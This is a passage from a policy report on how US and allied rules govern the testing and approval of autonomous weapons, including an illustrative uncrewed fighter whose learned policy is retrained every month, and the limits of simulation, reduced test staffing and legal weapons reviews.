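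The people at risk in such a trial have not agreed to take part, unlike a safety pilot on the X-62A, who knows that the agent is unproven, has read the test plan and can switch the agent off. Soldiers accept the dangers of war, but that does not mean they agree to be near an experimental weapon, and civilians accept neither. The Tornado's crew could not have protected themselves. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew had no cockpit indication of the failure.

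## The rules for testing weapons that can select targets

People who never agreed to take part in a weapon's trial depend on the rules about when it may leave testing. The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

That version is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have publicly announced a new version. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Outsiders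 might not see that notice, and they can examine only the 2023 text, which may no longer be in force.

### Which weapons need special approval

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by what the operator decides, regardless of how advanced the software is. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find them, rank them and time the shot.

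Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely the operator chooses the target. If a pilot orders a drone to attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft, the drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot orders it to attack any fighter of a certain model, it is acting as an autonomous one, because the pilot has chosen only a class of target. The combat drones that fired missiles in tests in 2026 were probably semi-autonomous in those tests, since a person gave the order to fire at a known target. The directive probably did not cover the X-62A's flights, because it excludes unarmed aircraft.

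Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also need their approval, so developers can't avoid the review by promising to leave the autonomous mode off.

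Some autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided the targets are objects such as missiles. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, although a Patriot was in that mode when it destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003. The exemption makes sense for a base under missile attack, but it relies on software to distinguish missiles from crewed aircraft. Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's ordinary tests.

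The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon claims, in a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment can mean deciding in advance how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. Testers therefore need to know which decisions a programme leaves to people before they can check whether people make them well.

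### Realistic tests, but no failure rate

The testing rules require developers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods in response to the weapon. A scripted opponent that flies the same attack every time would not meet this requirement. A better test would let experienced pilots study recordings of the agent's earlier fights and then try to beat it. They might find a weakness that random trials would miss.

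Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Before the weapon enters service, the three officials must confirm that crews can understand its displays and switch its functions on and off, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

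None of these requirements includes a number. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and the standard should match the consequences of attacking the wrong target. The directive makes the under secretary for research oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not set any itself. Under its definition of failure, minimising risk means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This prevents a weapon from passing simply because it never fires, but does not specify how many mistakes are acceptable.

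If a programme has no limit on its agent's error rate before trials begin, officials can decide what is acceptable after they have seen the results. Suppose an agent meets friendly aircraft 300 times in trials and never fires at them. This shows with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 1 in 100. One official could call that sufficient and another could refuse, and both would be following the directive. Setting the limit before the trials, as is done in careful simulator validation, would prevent this. The limit should vary by weapon, since a gun that shoots at drones over an empty sea needs less proof than a fighter that shares the sky with airliners.

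### An uncrewed fighter that changes every month

An operator gives a hypothetical uncrewed fighter an area and a time limit, and the fighter's learned policy selects which enemy aircraft to attack. The developers retrain the policy every month. The fighter is an autonomous weapon and fits none of the exemptions, so the three officials have to approve it twice before it enters service.

A later version needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved and put it outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define how much difference is substantial, so the table gives a reasonable interpretation.

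| Change in the monthly update | New senior review? | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, retrained to fly more smoothly | Probably not | Check that critical safety features still work |
| Retrained against a new kind of decoy | Depends on how different the decoy is | Add trials with the decoy and repeat the old ones |
| Cleared to fight over towns as well as the sea | Probably | Add trials with civilian aircraft and people below |
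| Allowed to attack trucks | Almost certainly | Test target recognition afresh |

If every monthly update counted as substantial, the officials would have to give 24 approvals a year, two for each version. If none did, small changes could add up. For example, if each update changed the decision to fire in 1 per cent of a fixed set of test encounters, after a year the policy could differ from the approved one in up to 12 per cent of them, although no single update looked important. Testers can catch this by comparing each version with the approved one as well as with last month's.

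The rules on retesting fit hand-written software better than learned policies. After the first operational test, a new or revised "operating state" needs extra testing, and changes to the table of which state can follow which may require a new operational test of the whole system. A programmer can list such states, such as patrolling, tracking, attacking and returning. A retrained network may keep the same list and still attack in situations where the old version would have waited. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes an operating state. The directive also requires appropriate testing after any change to the system, which includes retraining, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, decides how much testing each change needs.

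Live trials can cover only a small part of this testing. To show each month that the new version fails less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need to run about 100 live trials a day without a failure. The directive therefore calls for testers to check changed software with automated tools, such as simulation, "whenever feasible."

Developers could also limit their monthly updates to the part of the agent that manoeuvres, and freeze the part that identifies targets and releases weapons. Testers could then concentrate on how the two parts interact, which would still need testing because an aircraft that flies differently also sees its targets from different angles.

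The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so even an urgently needed fighter would have to meet them. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### A test manual that leaves out reinforcement learning

DoD Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI, is more detailed than the directive, but it does not cover this fighter's trained policy. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples that people have labelled, such as images of tanks. The December 2024 text excludes reinforcement learning, although agents trained that way had been flying the X-62A for two years by then. The department has promised to update the manual when test procedures for reinforcement learning mature.

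The fighter would still need operational testing under the directive and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers the department's systems generally. Its testers would have less guidance, but they could borrow some of the manual's methods, especially its rules on data. Under those rules, developers must not use training data to judge how well a system will perform in service. Developers and testers share one set of test data, and the testers keep a second, independent set to themselves. The independent set must include unfamiliar situations and allow for false inputs, and it should grow over time.

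An agent that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of training examples, because it creates its own experience in the simulator. The nearest equivalent of an independent test set is a collection of scenarios kept secret from the developers, preferably in a simulator they have not used for training. Monthly testing would gradually make this collection less independent unless testers retired some scenarios every month and told the developers only whether the agent had passed.

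The manual also warns that training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. Even if the training method for the imaginary fighter is successful, testers therefore have to examine the exact version of the model that will fly, after any compression needed to fit it onto the aircraft's computer.

Section 4171 of Title 10, the US law on testing major weapons before full production, allows computer modelling and simulation to support a live operational test but not to replace it entirely. The F-35 trials stayed within that limit while using an accredited simulator for 42 per cent of the planned missions.

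For the fighter, a programme would have to validate the simulator for the way the agent flies, state where the simulator is unproven, and use live flights for the parts of the test that can be flown. The law restricts simulated evidence less for later updates, because it concerns the test before full production. A fighter could therefore pass a mixed live and simulated test once and then be updated every month on simulated evidence alone, unless DOT&E ordered more flights.

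### Fewer people to do the checking

DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes, judges whether the tests were rigorous, and directs what happens after a change. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law.

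The cuts may not reduce safety if the office was repeating work that the armed services do well. But the office is valuable partly because it is separate from the people who want the weapon, as its years of criticism of the F-35 simulator showed. A smaller office might still examine the largest programmes as closely as it did the F-35 simulator, but have little time for a drone that changes every month.

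In an October 2026 report, Congress's auditor, GAO, examined how 10 Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets, followed the department's guidelines on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines. The division that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

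Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when lacking a monitoring plan is less worrying. The guidelines are not binding either. But an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval cannot enter service without monitoring, so a project that answered "don't know" would first have to be able to answer "yes". GAO was not measuring the effect of the cuts at DOT&E.

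The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for more simulation. One of its projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the exchange of lessons between simulators, developers and users. Faster simulators would help testers keep up with monthly updates, but they would also let developers produce new versions more quickly. They would not supply the missing data on an enemy missile that nobody has measured.

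### The argument over speed

When Hegseth announced plans for a new autonomous weapons command in September 2026, he argued that military procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In Ukraine, for example, drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to speed up adoption while keeping systems robust and controllable, so its supporters would deny that they are trading safety for speed.

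Hegseth makes this case in the most detail in his memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. One service must use another's test results where they cover the same need, and nobody may repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should issue interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

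Delaying a new weapon can also do harm. If 20 drones a month get through to a base and the weapon would stop half of them, a three-month delay lets 30 more through. But whether the delay is justified depends on whether the weapon would in fact stop half of them and how often it would shoot at a friendly helicopter. Commanders need test results to judge either risk. Reusing old results makes sense for an unchanged gun on a different base, but much less sense for a learned policy after retraining.

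Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, put the opposing case in a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could endanger American troops, allies and partners, and asked what would reduce the risk if the Pentagon shortened testing. Gallego's office also counts civilians in countries that host American forces among the people at risk. They are the people a Patriot-style mistake is likely to kill, and few of them have any say in how quickly a weapon enters service.

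Independent testing matters because even an honest developer can test the wrong things. Engineers who left false targets out of a simulator are unlikely to put them in the test. An office that wants to field weapons quickly also poses a risk if it can influence how others test them. The Pentagon's new office for unmanned systems will recommend where to invest and try out a buying process built on rapid testing and fielding. It can already influence testing priorities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

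Some of this disagreement is about staffing. If one test team needs six weeks for each version of the fighter, it can finish only eight of the twelve versions in a year. A second team would remove the queue without weakening any rule, whereas cutting testers makes the rules appear to cause the delay. More staff would not settle the harder question of how much evidence is enough, which the directive leaves open.

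Outsiders have little information to judge either side. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said very little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Congress has required an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, which should at least give its own committees a count.

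### Weapons reviews and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires member countries to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a member. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before a weapon enters service. Modifying a weapon also calls for a review.

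Article 36 does not prescribe a test or require a country to publish its findings. The lack of a prescribed test hardly matters for a rifle, because a lawyer can learn most of what they need from its design. But the lawfulness of a weapon that uses machine learning depends on how it behaves, which a lawyer can't determine by reading its millions of parameters. Hegseth's memo gives lawyers 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon after they receive the necessary information, but if the weapon uses machine learning, deciding what information is necessary may take longer than the review.

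Britain's Ministry of Defence also has a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, not just weapons, so a British version of the imaginary fighter would have to satisfy both JSP 936 and the Article 36 review. The American directive covers only weapons, but it names the officials who must approve them. Under either system, someone still has to decide whether this month's version has changed enough to need another review.

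Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed principles that include assessing risks during design, testing and deployment, but the principles set no standard of proof. The talks require consensus, so countries that build such weapons can block stricter rules. About 30 countries want a ban. The United States has opposed one, arguing that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Testers could examine that claim by giving pilots and the agent the same scenarios and comparing how many mistakes each makes.

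### What a reviewer can judge from a simulation

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Simulation has an advantage in testing compliance because testers always know which aircraft is an airliner and can count every wrong shot. They can also simulate situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner with a dead transponder descending towards a battle.

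A reviewer who sees only simulated tests learns only how the policy treats a simulated airliner. The policy might hold fire in 10,000 such encounters, but if the real radar makes an airliner look like a bomber once in 500 encounters and the simulator leaves this out, the same policy could fire at 20 real airliners in 10,000. Testers can partly check for this without endangering anyone by recording real sensor data on civilian aircraft, replaying it to each monthly version of the policy, and counting how often it would have fired. A recording can't show what the agent would have seen if it had flown a different path, so some live flights with no weapons on board would still be necessary.

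Proportionality is harder to judge in simulation. A good simulator might estimate that shooting down an aircraft over a particular town would kill two people on the ground, but the military advantage to weigh against those deaths depends on the commander's plan. The aircraft may be about to bomb a crowded port, or it may be going home without any missiles. A reviewer looking at simulated results months earlier can't know which, and more simulated fights would not help.

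The reviewer can still limit when the weapon may be used, for example by requiring a commander's recent approval for any target over land. Testers can then check whether the fighter holds its fire when the approval expires or the fight moves over a town, which is a much more definite test than proportionality.
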